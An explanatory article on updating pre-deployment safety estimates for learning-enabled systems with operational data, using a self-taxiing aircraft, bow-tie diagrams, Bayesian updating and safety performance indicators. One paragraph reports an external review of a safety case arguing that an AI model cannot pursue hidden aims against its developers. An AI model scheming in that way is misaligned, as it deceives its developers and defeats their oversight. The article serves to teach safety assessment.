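# Revising pre-deployment safety estimates with operational data in learning-enabled systems

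## What is estimated before deployment, and why it must be revised

A learning-enabled system has at least one component whose behaviour comes from training on data. Driverless cars are the best-known example. Before such a system enters service, its developers estimate how often hazardous events will occur and how reliably each safeguard will stop them, and a regulator or internal safety board approves the system partly on the basis of those estimates. Operation then produces evidence that the original analysts did not have, which statisticians can use to correct the estimates with Bayesian or frequentist methods.

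The estimates are usually part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Safety Cases* by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, new systems in the UK's defence, nuclear power and rail sectors need a safety case before approval.

### An aircraft that taxis itself

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) builds its method around an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A camera films the runway ahead, and a neural network estimates the aircraft's cross-track error and heading error from each image. Cross-track error is the sideways distance between the aircraft and the runway centreline, and heading error is the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway's. The network learned how to estimate these errors from images, rather than following a rule that a person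 wrote. A conventional controller then uses the estimates to steer. The network is a version of TaxiNet, which Boeing developed as an experiment. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes one version with roughly 100 layers and more than two million tunable parameters.

The harm to avoid is a lateral runway overrun, in which the aircraft leaves the side of the runway. Denney and Pai use a bow-tie diagram to show how this could happen. The diagram runs from initiating events on the left, through a hazard in the middle, to consequences on the right. On the paths between them are barriers, which are safeguards that stop one event from leading to a worse one. Denney, Pai and Whiteside report in *Model-driven Development of Safety Architectures* that their bow-tie diagrams helped win approval from the US Federal Aviation Administration to fly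 small drones beyond their pilots' sight.

The taxiing diagram covers one operating context: 25 knots, dusk, low visibility, a wet runway and no crosswind.

| Place in the diagram | Label | Taxiing example |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event | E1 | The controller malfunctions and steers the aircraft away from the centreline |
| Initiating event | E2 | The centreline markings are invisible or obscured |
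| Prevention barrier | B1 | Runtime monitoring |
| Prevention barrier | B2 | Controller failover |
| Prevention barrier | B3 | Redundancy |
| Prevention barrier | B4 | Perception failover |
| Hazard | E3 | The aircraft exceeds its allowed sideways offset from the centreline |
| Recovery barrier | B5 | Emergency braking |
| Consequence | E4 | The aircraft leaves the side of the runway |

A failover is a switch away from a component that can no longer be trusted. For example, perception failover disengages the neural network once the aircraft's position has deviated too far or for too long. The four prevention barriers act before E3, and emergency braking is the only barrier in this diagram that acts after it to keep a straying aircraft off the grass.

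### The quantities in the diagram

An event probability is the probability that a hazardous event occurs per unit of exposure. Exposure is the amount of operation, measured in units such as miles, flights or taxi operations. Denney and Pai use an illustrative probability of 0.05 for each of the two initiating events, or one in twenty taxi operations.

Barrier integrity is the probability that a barrier works when needed, under stated operating conditions. For perception failover, Denney and Pai suppose 24 successes in 32 flight tests, which gives an integrity of 0.75. In older work, Denney, Pai and Whiteside instead use "integrity" for the likelihood that a barrier fails dangerously, so a higher value is worse. They also use "hazard" for the operating context rather than for the loss of control at the centre of the diagram.

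A demand is an occasion on which a barrier has to act, and demands are usually much rarer than taxi operations. If markings are obscured in one taxi operation in twenty, a thousand operations include only about fifty demands on perception failover.

The target level of safety is the highest acceptable probability of a harmful outcome per unit of exposure, which in the example is one overrun per million taxi operations. To compare the system with that target, an analyst works through the diagram from left to right, calculating the probability that an initiating event occurs and the barriers on its path then fail. Denney and Pai estimate the probability of an overrun in the dusk-and-wet context at about 16 in a million.

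Whether that is good enough depends on how much taxiing happens at dusk in wet conditions. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the makers intend the system to operate, while the operational profile is how often each of those conditions occurs in actual use. Denney and Pai suppose that 10% of taxi operations fall in the dusk-and-wet context. That context alone contributes 1.6 overruns per million taxi operations, already above the target of one. They assume for the example that the approved baseline meets the target, so the figures illustrate the method and do not represent a realistic approval.

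The profile can matter more than anything else in the calculation. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split a set of TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated heading correctly on 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. They put those error patterns into a simplified model of the whole steering loop, in which the aircraft very probably starts straight and centred. The worst-case probability of straying too far from the centreline was 0.030 for a run in bright light and 0.551 for a run in the dark. On those worst-case figures, a fleet that makes one run in ten in the dark would stray on about 8% of runs, while a fleet with the same network and operational design domain that makes half its runs in the dark would stray on about 29%.

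### Why the first numbers are provisional

Thirty-two tests are too few to estimate the integrity of perception failover precisely. If the true value is 0.75, a second campaign of the same size could easily produce 21 successes or 27, and the analyst would then estimate 0.66 or 0.84. The overrun itself is far too rare to test for. At one per million taxi operations, a fleet that makes 100 taxi operations a day would have one every 27 years on average. The probability of an overrun is therefore always calculated from other estimates, and errors in those estimates affect the result.

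Engineers would prefer to prove that a component works than to count its failures. A test checks one input, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains, whereas a formal proof covers every input in a region. For a network $f$, a region $\mathcal{X}$ and a required property $\psi$, the proof has to establish

$$\forall x \in \mathcal{X}: \psi(f(x)).$$

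Researchers study local robustness more than any other property. A network is locally robust if its answer stays the same for every input within a small distance of one known sample. This property covers small disturbances to a particular image, but not a condition such as "a wet runway at dusk", because nobody has a mathematical description of all the images that condition can produce. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) observes that people who could write such a specification would probably not need the network. Watson and colleagues note that proof methods generally work only for networks of modest size, and that realistic sensors are hard to model. Their own method instead uses measured error rates, which are also estimates.

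An early version of TaxiNet shows how unevenly a learned component can fail. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, put it through more than 4,000 simulated runs of 30 seconds each, varying the weather, the time of day and the starting position. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first ten seconds and stay there. It managed this in 55.2% of runs, and in 9.1% it left the runway altogether. (Many runs began well off the centreline, up to 8 metres, so these are not forecasts of failure rates in service.) The failures clustered:

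- In the early morning, the light was too dim.
- About 1,450 metres down the runway, an intersection with another runway obscured the markings.
- On clear afternoons, the aircraft's own shadow moved across the camera image. When the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon trouble disappeared.

Fremont and colleagues then replayed the failures with the true position in place of the network's estimate, and the controller met the requirement every time, so errors in the network's estimates had caused all of the failures. Tests run only in the late morning would have missed most of them, and a shadow on a bright afternoon could easily be left off a list of initiating events.

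The same team retrained the network on more varied images. The best general-purpose retrained version met the requirement in 83% of runs and left the runway in 0.6%. This is a large improvement, but the earlier counts now describe a network that is no longer in use. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) concludes more generally that each safety claim needs a link to its evidence and to the assumptions under which that evidence stays valid.

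*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that older safety-critical industries such as aviation, rail and nuclear energy already maintain the safety case throughout a system's life. The paper reviews Google DeepMind's argument that an AI model lacks the ability to pursue hidden aims against its developers. It recommends using near misses and anomalous behaviour to update the assessment of remaining risk. It also finds that DeepMind's safety case sets no quantitative targets for reducing risk, so there is no approved number to check against operational data.

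### Practical drift and environment drift

An estimate that is perfect on the day of approval can still go out of date. Denney and Pai distinguish two ways this can happen, depending on whether the change occurs inside or outside the system.

Practical drift is the gradual loosening of safeguards in use, which raises risk before any accident occurs. Suppose an airport wants each aircraft to spend less time on the runway. On a large, dry runway in clear weather, the operator lets the neural network stay engaged a little longer before perception failover cuts it off, or allows a wider offset from the centreline. Traffic moves faster without an accident, which the operator takes as confirmation and loosens something else. Each step is a reasonable trade, not an attempt to evade the rules, and Denney and Pai compare it to driving with the flow of traffic above the speed limit. But the safety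 case still describes the tighter safeguards, and the risk is no longer at the level the regulator approved.

Environment drift is change outside the boundary. For example, ground crews may repaint markings less often, or the fleet may start serving a foggier airport. Either change raises the probability of E2 in the taxiing diagram, even though the aircraft itself has not changed.

Uniting Aviation's *Safety Management Manual (SMM)*, which carries the guidance of the International Civil Aviation Organization, describes practical drift as a departure "due to external influences", a definition that includes part of what Denney and Pai would call environment drift. The manual lists among the causes technology that does not perform as predicted, interactions with other systems and a shortage of resources. It takes the idea of practical drift from Scott Snook, who holds that it is inevitable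 in any system.

Their narrower usage suggests where to look for each kind of drift, since practical drift should show up mainly in barrier integrities and environment drift in event probabilities. The separation is less clear with a learned component. The results of Watson and colleagues imply that a move from bright to dark conditions, which changes only the surroundings, would degrade the network's own performance. A fall in a measured integrity therefore does not prove that somebody relaxed a safeguard.

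### Revision between missions and risk calculation during one

Updating the risk can mean two different calculations, one of which runs while the aircraft is moving. Asaadi and colleagues built a probabilistic model that uses the latest camera image and the network's estimates to forecast the aircraft's true position about two seconds ahead, in steps of a third of a second. If the model gives a probability of 30% or more that the aircraft is over 2 metres from the centreline, the claim that it is taxiing safely no longer holds. The software uses these results to command the aircraft to stop, slow down or continue.

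The other calculation runs between missions and uses data from many taxi operations, perhaps across a whole fleet, to check whether the numbers in the approved bow-tie diagram are still right. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) calls the first calculation the inner loop and this one the outer loop. The inner loop must produce an answer within moments for a machine to act on. The outer loop produces a revised estimate for people to examine, which can change what they are willing to approve. For example, an aircraft can stop correctly every time the inner loop requires it, while the outer loop shows that these stops now happen twice as often as the safety case assumed.

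### What a posterior and a confidence bound mean

An analyst can report a revised integrity for the outer loop in Bayesian or frequentist terms. The two reports often contain similar numbers with different meanings.

Suppose a barrier has worked on all of its first ten demands. A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown integrity before the new data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. If the prior treats every integrity between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the posterior gives a 95% probability that the integrity is above 0.76. This is a probability about the integrity itself, and an analyst with a different prior would get a different figure from the same ten demands.

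A frequentist analyst treats the integrity as a fixed number and assigns it no probability. The ten successes yield a 95% lower confidence bound of 0.74, because a barrier with an integrity of 0.74 would succeed ten times in a row only about 5% of the time. The 95% describes the procedure, which over many repeated uses will produce bounds at or below the true value at least 95% of the time. A common mistake is to read it as a 95% probability that this barrier's integrity exceeds 0.74, which would require a prior that the frequentist has not used.

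Both calculations assume that the ten demands were independent, that the integrity stayed constant, and that the demands arose in the conditions the claim covers, so ten successes at noon do not support either claim about dusk.

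## Counting the same thing in tests and in operation

A record of ten successes on ten demands is reliable only if someone noticed every demand and judged each outcome by the same rule. To revise the estimated integrity of perception failover, an analyst adds field counts to the 24 successes and 8 failures from the flight tests. The total is meaningful only if the test team and the operator defined "failure" and "demand" the same way.

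### Defining a failure and a demand

In a flight test, the team can create a demand, for example by covering the markings, and watch whether failover disengages the network. In service, demands aren't labeled, so the analyst needs a rule for finding them in the recorded data. Denney and Pai have no such rule and instead count the taxi operations in the dusk-and-wet context, subtract the failed disengagements and treat the rest as successes. An operation with clear markings that didn't need failover therefore counts as a success, which inflates the revised integrity.

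They also don't define "failed disengagement". A usable definition might be that a demand begins when the aircraft goes more than 2 metres from the centreline while the network is steering, and failover fails if the network is still engaged one second later. This distance has to be measured by another source, such as satellite positioning, because the network's own estimate may be wrong.

The definition then has to stay fixed even if the operator changes the barrier, because otherwise an operator could improve a barrier's record by weakening the barrier. Suppose the operator relaxes failover so that it acts at 3 metres. A disengagement at 3 metres then meets the relaxed requirement but is still a failure under the flight-test definition. Denney and Pai keep the original metric.

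US nuclear plants use finer categories. Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates* separates a pump that fails to start from one that starts and then fails to keep running, and both from a pump that is out of service for testing or maintenance. Similarly, failover can fail to disengage the network, hand the steering to a backup that fails a few seconds later, or be unavailable because a technician switched it off. Flight tests provide little evidence about the last case, because the test team makes sure failover is on.

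How much operation counts as one demand also matters. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor in a self-driving car that checks each manoeuvre the driving software proposes and either allows it or intervenes. They count each of the monitor's decisions as one demand, rather than each camera or lidar sample behind it. Even so, a monitor that decides ten times a second makes 80 decisions during an eight-second encounter with a cyclist, and those decisions are hardly independent.

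Salako and Muhammad tested how much this matters by letting each outcome depend on the one before. In their worst-case analysis, if there is any doubt about independence, confidence rises at first as failure-free decisions accumulate, then falls back towards zero, because a very long run without failures could come from easy conditions that happened to persist. For the taxiing aircraft, it is safer to count each excursion from the centreline as one demand, however many camera images it contains.

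### Failures that leave no trace

If failover fails to disengage the network but the aircraft drifts back to the centreline anyway, nobody brakes or files a report. Koopman (2020), in *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)*, gives the example of a car with two redundant computers, one of which crashes every ten minutes. The car drives normally all day because the other computer keeps working. But if the safety case assumes one crash a year, both computers will fail together far sooner than expected. The log therefore has to record what each barrier did, as well as what happened to the vehicle.

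Misses are harder to find, since a sensor that overlooks an object has nothing to record. Koopman suggests using disagreement between redundant sensors. If three sensors decide by majority vote, the software can log each time one is outvoted. This finds many misses without human labelling, but not those where all three sensors overlook the object.

People also leave failures out of reports, which can greatly reduce the counts. Suppose the integrity of failover has fallen to 0.6. The chance of recording two or fewer failures in ten demands is 17% if every failure is recorded, and 68% if half go unrecorded. Engineers on a test flight probably record nearly everything, so under-reporting in service makes a barrier appear to improve after deployment.

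Near misses, such as a disengagement that came very late but still worked, are common enough to count and may warn of worse events. They need a separate tally, because if the test team scored them as successes and the analyst counts them as failures in the field, the analyst will find a deterioration that never happened. If the test team recorded the offset at each disengagement, the analyst can later apply one definition of a near miss to both sets of data.

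Koopman also recommends counting how often a fallback acts and how often it works. A fallback that works 90% of the time instead of an assumed 99% lets through ten times as many events.

### Running a component in shadow mode

In shadow mode, a new component receives live inputs and records what it would have done, while the existing controller continues to run the system. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places this stage after simulation and before a limited release. Shadow mode lets the analyst observe the component under real operating conditions without the risk of acting on a bad output. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose scoring each shadow output as a success or a failure and using the scores in a Bayesian estimate.

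Shadow mode finds some faults that sandbox tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) compared the two for upgrades to robot software. In an average run, shadow mode exposed 8 cases of unstable retrying and 17 cases of drift from policy that the sandbox tests had missed. The sandbox tests were still useful because they had already caught every decline in recovery behaviour and most of the timeouts.

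A component in shadow mode does not control the system, so its mistakes do not affect its later inputs. On the runway, a shadow network would receive images from an aircraft that another controller steers, probably close to the centreline. The network's errors would never move the aircraft to an unusual position where the next image is harder to interpret. Shadow data can therefore be used to estimate errors per image, but not to directly estimate excursions per taxi operation.

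Each observation must also be assigned to the right operating condition. Herd and colleagues ran an object detector on a labelled set of driving images. It found 2,758 of 4,242 people in clear daylight, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Filing 1% of the daylight results under fog would raise the apparent detection rate in fog from 23% to about 51%. When Herd and colleagues simulated such mistakes, the estimates rose most where data were scarce. If the condition is uncertain, they divide the observation between the possible conditions. For example, if there is an 80% chance that it was raining when a failure occurred, they add 0.8 of a failure to the rain count and 0.2 to the dry count.

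They also acknowledge that they count all misses equally, although missing a nearby pedestrian in plain view is much worse than missing a distant one behind a parked car.

### Establishing the correct answer afterwards

Scoring a decision requires a way to determine what the right decision was. For the vehicle monitor, Salako and Muhammad fix the rule for this in advance and keep it independent of the monitor's output. The right decision is to intervene if the proposed manoeuvre would have broken a stated safety condition, and otherwise to allow it.

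When the monitor allows a manoeuvre and nothing else interferes, the next few seconds of recorded data show whether allowing it was right. If an intervention makes the car brake and it stops safely, braking may still have been unnecessary. The recording doesn't show what would have happened without the intervention, so the analyst has to reconstruct that from the data recorded beforehand.

Salako and Muhammad cite two ways of doing this. Terrosi and colleagues recorded simulated drives and replayed them with the safety monitor switched on, so they had each drive with and without the monitor. Schwall and colleagues used data from Waymo's cars on public roads, where only one version of each drive exists, so they simulated the paths the cars would have taken and how other road users might have reacted. Whether the simulation produces a collision therefore depends partly on a model of how quickly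 another driver brakes.

The same problem arises on the runway if failover disengages the network at 2.5 metres and the backup steers the aircraft back. If the analyst models the network's error as persistent, the aircraft would have kept drifting, and failover met a genuine demand. If the error came from a passing shadow and the analyst models the network as recovering within two seconds, there was no demand and the disengagement was a false alarm. The analyst can at least record which model was used for each label and repeat the count with a plausible alternative. Salako and Muhammad do not include labelling errors in their analysis, so their results depend on every label being right.

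### Logs that omit the type of failure

Salako and Muhammad use invented figures to illustrate a well-kept log. It covers 50,000 decisions made under one set of conditions with one software version. The monitor intervened needlessly twice (false alarms), allowed an unsafe manoeuvre twice (misses), and was correct the other 49,996 times. A less detailed log would record only that there were four failures, not which kind each was.

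The missing detail appears harmless if the claim is about the total probability of failure, since there are four failures either way. But the two logs have different likelihoods. Let $p$ be the probability of a false alarm on each decision and $q$ the probability of a miss. For $n$ decisions with $k_1$ false alarms and $k_2$ misses, the detailed log has the likelihood

$$p^{k_1}q^{k_2}(1-p-q)^{n-k_1-k_2},$$

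whereas a log that records only $k$ failures has

$$(p+q)^{k}(1-p-q)^{n-k}.$$

Salako and Muhammad use conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from a few justified prior beliefs and derives the worst conclusion consistent with them. Before operation, their assessor is 90% confident that the monitor meets a target total failure probability of at most $1.09\times10^{-10}$ per decision. The assessor also believes that no monitor is perfect, so the failure probability cannot fall below some positive floor. Salako and Muhammad ask how confident the assessor can be, after seeing the log, that $p+q$ is no higher than some required bound.

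Four theorems answer it, all with the same formula. When the target is at least as strict as the bound, the lowest justifiable confidence is

$$\frac{a\,L_{\text{good}}}{a\,L_{\text{good}}+(1-a)\,L_{\text{bad}}}.$$

Here $a$ is the prior confidence of 0.9, $L_{\text{good}}$ is the lowest likelihood of the log for any monitor that meets the target, and $L_{\text{bad}}$ is the highest likelihood for any monitor that exceeds the bound. These choices give the least favourable reading of the log that the prior beliefs allow. The theorems differ in what the log records and in what the floor applies to.

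| Log | Floor applies to | Theorem | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the type | Total failure probability | 1 | Confidence recovers fairly quickly |
| Omits the type | Each type separately | 2 | Confidence recovers fairly quickly |
| Records the type | Total failure probability | 3 | Confidence drops to zero and never recovers |
| Records the type | Each type separately | 4 | Confidence recovers very slowly |

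With no failures, all four theorems give the same answer. Salako and Muhammad suppose that a monitor has reached 95% confidence through a clean run and then fails once. If the clean run was about $9\times10^{11}$ decisions, an assessor whose log omits the type needs roughly 9 billion further successes to return to 95%. Under Theorem 4, with a floor of $10^{-15}$ for each type, returning to 95% takes about $10^{13}$ successes, roughly a thousand times more. If 10,000 cars drove without pause and each made ten decisions a second, the first total would take about a day and the second about three years. Under Theorem 3, no number of further successes restores 95% confidence.

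Theorem 3 holds because the assessor's beliefs do not exclude a monitor that meets the target but is incapable of a false alarm, with misses making up its whole failure probability. If all good monitors were of that kind, a single false alarm would prove that the monitor being assessed is not a good one. A log that omits the failure type can never produce this contradiction. Under Theorem 4, the floor makes a false alarm from a good monitor extremely unlikely instead of impossible. By the formula, a floor a thousand times higher reduces the required successes by only a little more than half.

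An assessor may reasonably object that nobody believes in monitors that cannot raise false alarms. Salako and Muhammad reply that the stated evidence does not rule out such monitors, even if the assessor doesn't believe in them. They also describe their targets as illustrative, so the trillions are not requirements for an actual car. The practical danger is that an assessor applies a cautious method to a coarse log and assumes the result must be cautious, although the method guarantees the worst conclusion only for the evidence the assessor put into it.

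If the failure types cannot be recovered, the assessor can calculate the confidence for every possible split between false alarms and misses, and report the lowest. Two failures, for example, could be two false alarms, two misses or one of each. With a lower bound only on the total failure rate, the lowest confidence is still zero, so the assessor also needs evidence that each type of failure occurs at some minimum rate.

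### Choosing the threshold of a safety indicator

A safety indicator combines a metric, a threshold and an exposure to turn a count into an alarm. For perception failover, Denney and Pai allow at most 2 failures in 10 taxi operations. They add one standard deviation (0.0754) to the flight-test integrity of 0.75 to get a lower limit of 0.8254, then accept 8 successes in 10 as confirming the barrier's performance. But 8 in 10 is 0.80, which is below that limit, so their rule would require 9 successes.

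The indicator is also a poor judge of the barrier. If failover has exactly its expected integrity of 0.75, it will breach the threshold about 47% of the time over ten demands. If it has deteriorated so badly that it works only half the time, it will still pass about 5% of the time. The binomial distribution gives these error rates, and shows what other choices would do:

| Failures allowed | Barrier with integrity 0.75 breaches | Barrier with integrity 0.50 passes |
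|---|---|---|
| 2 in 10 demands | 47% | 5% |
| 1 in 10 demands | 76% | 1% |
| 8 in 40 demands | 70% | 0.01% |
| 14 in 40 demands | 5% | 4% |

If the threshold stays at 20% failures, more data make a healthy barrier more certain to breach it, because an integrity of 0.75 means 25% failures. With 40 demands, the threshold can instead be set between the failure rates of the healthy and degraded barriers. Allowing up to 14 failures makes both error rates about 5%. Smaller declines remain hard to detect. A barrier whose integrity has slipped to 0.65 would pass 57% of the time.

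These figures apply to exposure counted in demands, but Denney and Pai count it in taxi operations. If the markings are obscured in one operation in twenty, ten operations produce an average of 0.5 demands. A failover that never worked would then pass the indicator about 99% of the time.

Counting real demands takes longer. A fleet that performs 100 taxi operations a day, a tenth of them at dusk in wet conditions, would encounter 10 demands in about 20 days and 40 in about 80. Checking more often in the meantime adds false alarms.

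### Indicators in UL 4600

UL 4600, a voluntary safety standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case with safety performance indicators attached to its claims. UL Standards & Engagement published the third edition in March 2023 (*Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). Koopman and Kane (2021) explain in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* that a measurement such as "1% misses on camera 1" becomes an indicator only when it has a threshold and is tied to a claim in the safety case that becomes false when the measurement crosses that threshold. UL states that the standard sets no pass/fail criteria or acceptable risk levels, so the developer has to choose and justify the thresholds.

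If a healthy barrier breaches an indicator 47% of the time, a breach is not enough to show that the safety claim is false. Koopman and Kane account for chance in accidents. If the safety case allows one incident of a given type per 100 million kilometres, a single car having such an incident does not refute it, and the developer has to look at the whole fleet's exposure. By the same reasoning, a breach of the 14-in-40 indicator is fair evidence against a barrier integrity of 0.75, because a barrier that good would rarely cause one.

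A pass is weaker evidence. As Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, point out, a claim can be false while its indicator still passes. They list several requirements in the standard that bear on counting:

- Developers may not rely only on lagging indicators, which count events such as collisions after they happen. They also need leading ones, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe.
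- The standard highly recommends comparing what the leading indicators predicted with what the lagging ones later show, and recalibrating the leading ones.
- Developers must link indicator data to the configuration that produced them, so that failures of an old network do not end up in the record of its retrained successor.

For perception, the standard's voting draft asked for both false negative and false positive rates, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021). A developer who keeps both rates has the breakdown by failure type that Salako and Muhammad's analysis needs.

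Ratiu and colleagues also propose indicators that check the other indicators. One of them raises an alarm when a high-level claim fails even though every indicator beneath it has passed. In the runway example, this would happen if an aircraft exceeded its allowed offset while the counts for all four prevention barriers were acceptable. The alarm would mean that either the bow-tie diagram lacks a path to the hazard or one of the barriers is failing in a way that the indicators don't count.

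## Revising a barrier estimate and the accident risk with Bayes' theorem

Once successes and failures are counted by one rule, an analyst can revise the estimate of a barrier's integrity with Bayes' theorem, which makes the posterior proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood. For success-or-failure data, a beta prior reduces this calculation to little more than adding the counts to the prior's parameters. The taxiing example applies this method to perception failover and to obscured markings, then uses both results in the bow-tie diagram to revise the risk of a runway overrun.

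### Updating the integrity of perception failover

Let $p$ be the unknown integrity of perception failover. The beta distribution describes uncertainty about a quantity between 0 and 1, and its density is proportional to

$$p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}.$$

The mean of a beta distribution is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Raising $\alpha$ moves the distribution towards 1, raising $\beta$ moves it towards 0, and raising both in proportion makes it narrower. Denney and Pai set $\alpha$ to 24, the number of successes in the flight tests, and $\beta$ to 8, the number of failures. The prior is therefore Beta(24, 8), with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.075.

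They then suppose that the operator relaxes failover so that it acts later. In ten taxi operations at dusk in wet conditions, failover fails four times by the original definition. For $y$ successes and $x$ failures the likelihood is proportional to $p^y(1-p)^x$, so multiplying it by the prior just adds the exponents:

$$p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}\times p^{y}(1-p)^{x}=p^{\alpha+y-1}(1-p)^{\beta+x-1}.$$

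The result is another beta distribution, Beta($\alpha+y$, $\beta+x$). With six more successes and four more failures, it is Beta(30, 12), and the mean integrity falls from 0.75 to 30/42, or 0.714. The middle 95% of the posterior runs from about 0.57 to 0.84. The probability that the integrity is below 0.75 rises from 47% to 68%, which is weak evidence of a decline.

Statisticians call a prior conjugate if the posterior belongs to the same family of distributions. With a conjugate prior, the analyst can update after every taxi operation or once a month and reach the same answer. Denney and Pai chose beta priors partly for this convenience. They warn that the binomial likelihood may be suitable only at first, and someone has to recheck its conditions as data accumulate.

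The posterior mean is also a weighted average, which *Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors* (2016) makes visible by describing the prior through its mean and its strength. The strength is $\alpha+\beta$, the number of tests the prior is worth. In the taxiing example,

$$0.714=\frac{32}{42}\times 0.75+\frac{10}{42}\times 0.60.$$

The strength of the prior matters as much as its mean. *Bayesian Statistics* (2024) finds no consistent choice of beta parameters in reliability studies, and cites one that used Beta(3, 1) and another that used Beta(7.2, 0.8). Beta(3, 1) has the same mean as the flight-test prior but carries the weight of only four tests, so the same ten taxi operations would lower its mean to 0.643. When the prior and the data disagree badly, the update still averages them and does not widen the posterior to reflect the disagreement. This problem is known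 as prior–data conflict.

### A barrier that has never failed a test

Using raw test counts as the prior's parameters works for perception failover because it failed eight times. Suppose another barrier passed all 32 of its tests. The same method gives Beta(32, 0), which is not a probability distribution because both parameters must be above zero. With $\beta=0$, the density rises so steeply near $p=1$ that its total area is infinite. The formula for the mean still gives 1, and an analyst who put that into the bow-tie diagram would conclude that nothing ever gets past this barrier. Further successes would not help, since the second parameter stays at zero until the barrier fails. The method therefore does not work for the best barriers, where a realistic estimate of the remaining failures matters most.

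The remedy is to start with a prior from before the tests and add the test counts to its parameters. Using the raw counts alone amounts to starting from Beta(0, 0), which is improper. Two common choices are the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats every integrity as equally likely, and the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which puts more weight near 0 and 1. The Jeffreys prior comes from a rule that gives equivalent answers whether the analyst works with probabilities, odds or some other scale.

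| Starting prior | Mean failure probability after 8 failures in 32 tests | After 0 failures in 32 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(0, 0), i.e. raw counts | 0.250 | 0 (no proper distribution) |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.258 | 0.015 |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.265 | 0.029 |

The choice between the uniform and Jeffreys priors hardly matters with eight failures, but with no failures the uniform prior gives nearly twice the failure probability. This ratio does not shrink with more failure-free tests. After 1,000 of them, the estimates are about 1 in 1,000 with the uniform prior and 1 in 2,000 with the Jeffreys prior. If a path has two barriers with no recorded failures, the choice of prior changes its calculated risk by a factor of nearly four.

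BMW used the uniform prior to assess its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks elsewhere. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) estimate the failure probability after $k$ failures in $n$ demands as $(k+1)/(n+2)$, the posterior mean under that prior. They consider this generally conservative because the prior mean is one failure in every two demands.

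The paper's example has three sensors that vote on whether to brake for a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. The estimated miss probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. (A later example in the paper prints these estimates ten times too small.) If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two of them miss the same pedestrian is $1.1\times10^{-5}$. With Jeffreys priors it would be $5.7\times10^{-6}$, and with raw counts $2.0\times10^{-6}$. The same test results therefore give three different answers, and the highest is more than five times the lowest.

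It is sensible to calculate the risk with both proper priors. If the decision depends on which one the analyst uses, the barrier needs more testing. Even the uniform prior is far from the most cautious option. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) finds that, when failures are few, supporting the same claim takes roughly ten times as many demands with conservative Bayesian inference as with a beta prior.

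### Events counted per hour

Some events have no natural number of trials. A controller can malfunction at any moment while the aircraft taxis, so the analyst counts malfunctions over hours of operation. The usual model is a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$. The conjugate prior for $\lambda$ is the gamma distribution, Gamma($a$, $b$), which has a mean of $a/b$. After $M$ events in $T$ hours, the posterior is

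$$\text{Gamma}(a+M,\;b+T).$$

Here $a$ represents the number of earlier events and $b$ the number of earlier hours. Suppose that testing produced 2 malfunctions in 400 hours, and that the first 200 hours of service produce 3 more. The prior Gamma(2, 400) has a mean of 0.005 per hour. The posterior Gamma(5, 600) has a mean of 0.0083 per hour, which is again a weighted average, of 0.005 from the tests and 0.015 from service. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) gives the weights, which are equal when the hours in service equal the hours the prior represents.

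The bow-tie diagram uses a probability per taxi operation. For rare events, this is approximately the rate multiplied by the duration, so at 0.0083 malfunctions per hour, the probability of a malfunction during a six-minute taxi is about 0.0008.

The choice of prior is again a difficulty when the record shows no failures. Werling and colleagues use a flat prior, which gives an estimated rate of $(M+1)/T$ for $M$ failures in $T$ hours. If lane-keeping has no failures in 2,000 hours, the estimate is $1/2000$, or $5\times10^{-4}$ per hour. The Jeffreys prior adds half a failure instead of one, which halves the estimate to $2.5\times10^{-4}$ per hour.

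### From the barrier to the runway overrun

Perception failover matters only as part of a path. If the barriers fail independently, the probability that obscured markings (event E2) lead to an overrun is

$$\Pr(E_2)\times(1-b_4)\times r\times(1-b_5),$$

where $b_4$ and $b_5$ are the integrities of failover and braking, and $r$ is the probability that the other prevention barriers fail. Because both paths are improbable, adding the corresponding product for controller malfunctions gives very nearly the probability of an overrun.

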